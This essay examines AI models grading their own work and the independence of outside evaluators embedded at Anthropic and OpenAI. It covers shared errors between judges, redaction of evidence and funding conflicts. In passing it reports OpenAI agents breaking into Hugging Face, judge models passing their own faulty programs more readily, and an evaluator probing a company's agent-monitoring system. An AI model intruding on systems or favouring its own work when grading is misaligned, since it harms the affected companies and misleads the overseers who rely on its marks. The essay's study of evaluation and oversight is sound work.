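Suppose the coding model treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a program that gives 2100 a 29 February, checks the program and finds nothing wrong. A frozen copy will pass it too, and so will ten copies voting together, because voting cancels out random errors but not an error that every copy shares.

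Suppose 100 of the 1,000 programs are wrong because of false beliefs like this one. A copy of the model shares those beliefs and passes all 100. An unrelated judge that overlooks one fault in five passes 20. A judge that shares half of the false beliefs passes the 50 programs affected by them and a fifth of the other 50, or 60 in total. It catches 40 faulty programs, compared with 80 for the unrelated judge, even if it comes from another company and has no stake in the result.

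In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much difference changing the judge makes, using 378 moves from nine games of a crisis exercise. For each move, a player stated the odds of success, a judge turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the dice rolls the same, so an outcome could change only if the judge's ruling did.

When the judge could set the target freely, running the same model a second time changed 14–16% of the outcomes. When the judge started from a number in a rulebook and could only adjust it, a second run changed 3–6%. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 3 percentage points more than a second run did, and nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

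These figures measure how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right, and grading programs may work differently. They still suggest caution about using another company's model for a second opinion. Much of its disagreement with the first judge may be noise that a second run of the first judge would also have produced, and the two may agree because they make the same mistake.

The Law Lords faced a similar problem with Amnesty and its charity, and considered control and shared purpose rather than just their separate legal forms. For models, the relevant connection is shared error, which evaluators can measure by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. Some extra overlap is normal because some questions are hard for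 all models. But if the two keep giving the *same* wrong answer, the second model should not count as another party, even if a different developer built it.

A model from a different family is therefore a reasonable first choice, but the measured overlap is better evidence than the family name. Tests with known answers are safer still, because the result of running the program for 2100 doesn't depend on a grader's beliefs about leap years. But somebody has to think of testing that year, and a model that writes its own tests will probably leave it out.

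People make mistakes too, but often different ones from a model's. They are also expensive, so a company will usually ask them to check only a sample. If the company sends them only the programs with low marks, which look most in need of attention, they will never see the leap-year error, because the model gave that program a high mark. The sample should also include programs with high marks, chosen at random.

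Leaving the grades out of training doesn't fix a model's blind spots, and the model will still hold any false beliefs in a new conversation. On this explanation, self-grading is acceptable as a first check if someone else can correct it, which is roughly how the law treats a trial judge whose rulings can be appealed.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A self-assessment can be close to the truth and still give outsiders little reason to rely on it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.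 It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but people who read only the public version could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

AI companies have begun to address doubts about self-grading by letting evaluators work inside them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors. In the first AI trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

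Outsiders also review companies' written arguments. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic assessed the danger of its models automating research. It then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, and promised another review if any further changes affected its opinions.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

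The terms for outside evaluators differ between AI companies. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR says that donations fund its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic brought in METR | OpenAI signed up Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
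| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Money | METR relies on donations, though AI companies have supplied access and tokens for running their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
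| Publication | METR publishes its findings | Transluce publishes its findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access and redactions, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an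 essential part of the agreement.

Goodfire has a different role, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this role to contract work. Such work may be useful for safety, but it does little for public acceptance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers agreed.

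Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it had given METR.

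The point about social ties concerns apparent bias, and choosing different staff could partly address it. The point about authority is harder to address, because both companies chose their evaluators and either could decide not to invite a harsh one back. Justice Kennedy worried in Caperton's case about a man choosing the judge in his own cause without the other side's consent, and the same worry applies here, with the public as the other side.

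### A verdict without most of the evidence

Readers of METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had to rely partly on METR's word. METR said at the top of the report that Anthropic had let it share its main conclusions freely but had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

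*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) is Anthropic's 4 December reply to a British parliamentary committee that had asked it for an explanation. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic broadly agreed. White declined to give the committee the missing evidence because it could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

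The reason is plausible, and Anthropic allowed an unflattering conclusion to be published. But Anthropic's own conduct was in question, and it decided what the public could see, much as a challenged judge decides whether to step aside. The report is still worth more than a self-assessment, because METR saw the evidence and could have disagreed. Readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, though, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

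Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company only a narrow right to redact evaluators' reports. Evaluators would keep editorial control, say whether anything missing was material to their conclusions, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

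Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more suspicious of the embedded model. They argue that companies still control what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what gets disclosed. Once evaluation on those terms becomes normal, independent evaluators may end up serving the developers. They want licensed evaluators, an outside body to oversee them, and a separation between the evaluator and the company that pays.

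Evaluators' financial interests are a real difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. A firm that invests so much will want AI companies to keep hiring it. The Mississippi justices whose pay depended on the number of cases had a similar reason to please the people who brought those cases. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

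Companies also influence the standards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. A short delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but it would be easier to accept if OpenAI had not written the standard.

New laws may help, though some require little. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers by showing expertise, independence and sound methods. The law does not require developers to use these verifiers. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment by licensed evaluators every six months.

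Under the legitimacy explanation, therefore, using a different model as judge is not enough. A company that has a rival's model grade its programs is still judging its own cause if it writes the instructions, runs the test several times and publishes the best result.

### The case for self-grading

Outside judges are not always worth the trouble. Model judges can cost a small fraction of what people do, and there may be far too much material for people to read. METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Outside evaluators may therefore depend on model judges too. If they use the developer's own model to read the developer's records, that model may share the blind spots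 of the system under investigation, even though the evaluators' institution is independent.

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation has the files it read and the reasoning it wrote. Outsiders often lack this material, and Transluce had to negotiate for access to OpenAI's raw reasoning records. But models overrate their own code when they review it in the same conversation. Where confidentiality allows, it is better to give the reasoning to a different judge, which can then see why the model took each step without having taken the steps itself. That judge should also check the results, since a persuasive explanation can accompany a faulty program.

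The strongest argument for self-grading is that the model that wrote a very difficult program may be the best available judge of it. In one programming test, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it was also far more likely to pass its own faulty programs than other models' faulty programs.

Whether to use such a judge depends on what the marks are for. Suppose two models each write 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. The first model, acting as judge, wrongly passes ten of its own faulty programs but only one of its rival's. A less able but neutral judge wrongly passes 20 from each. If both judges pass all the good programs, the results are:

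| | First model as judge | Neutral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs caught, out of 200 | 189 | 160 |
| First model's score | 910 | 920 |
| Rival's score | 901 | 920 |

A company that wants to find bugs before a release should use the first judge, because it catches 29 more. A customer choosing between the two models should prefer the neutral judge, which correctly finds the models equal. The first judge makes fewer mistakes, but most of them favour itself, so it wrongly rates itself the better model.

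The rule of necessity would let a model grade itself when no other judge is capable of doing so. This exception covers fewer tasks than it might seem to, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a simple program that can't sort a list may still be able to test whether the list is in order. Evaluators can also divide a difficult task into parts, test the parts they can, and leave only the rest for the model to grade. Other capable judges may become available within months, so an evaluator who relied on necessity once should look for them before the next test.

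### What an evaluator should disclose

Epstein observes that a typical evaluation describes the model under test in detail and the judge in a single sentence. His remedy is an "adjudication statement", a published paragraph on how the grading worked. When a model grades itself, that paragraph should cover at least the following:

- **The judge.** The evaluator should name the exact version that did the grading and say how it is related to the model under test. Kalkar and colleagues would require a fresh assessment when a company updates its model, and the same caution makes sense for a judge.
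- **What the judge saw.** Readers need to know whether it graded in the original conversation or a new one, and whether it saw the model's reasoning or any label naming the author.
- **What depended on the marks.** They might have gone into training, into a decision to release the model, or only into a report.
- **How steady the marks were.** The evaluator should run the judge again and report how many verdicts changed. It should also say how many verdicts each conclusion rests on. One published finding from Epstein's exercise depended on just 15.
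- **What other judges found.** This means giving the result with the self-judge left out, and comparing how often it passed its own known mistakes and other models' known mistakes.
- **Who controlled the result.** The evaluator should say who chose the judge, who paid, and who could remove anything before publication.

Readers can also learn from a missing item. If an evaluator has no results from other judges because it never used any, readers should treat the score as the model's assessment of itself.

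Disclosure has limits. In the experiment with the jar of coins, people who knew that their adviser was biased still did not correct for it enough. A reader who learns that a model graded itself is in much the same position and cannot know whether to take off two points or ten. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. The evaluator should therefore publish the outputs and marking instructions with the scores wherever confidentiality allows, so that anyone who distrusts the judge can have another one grade the same outputs.
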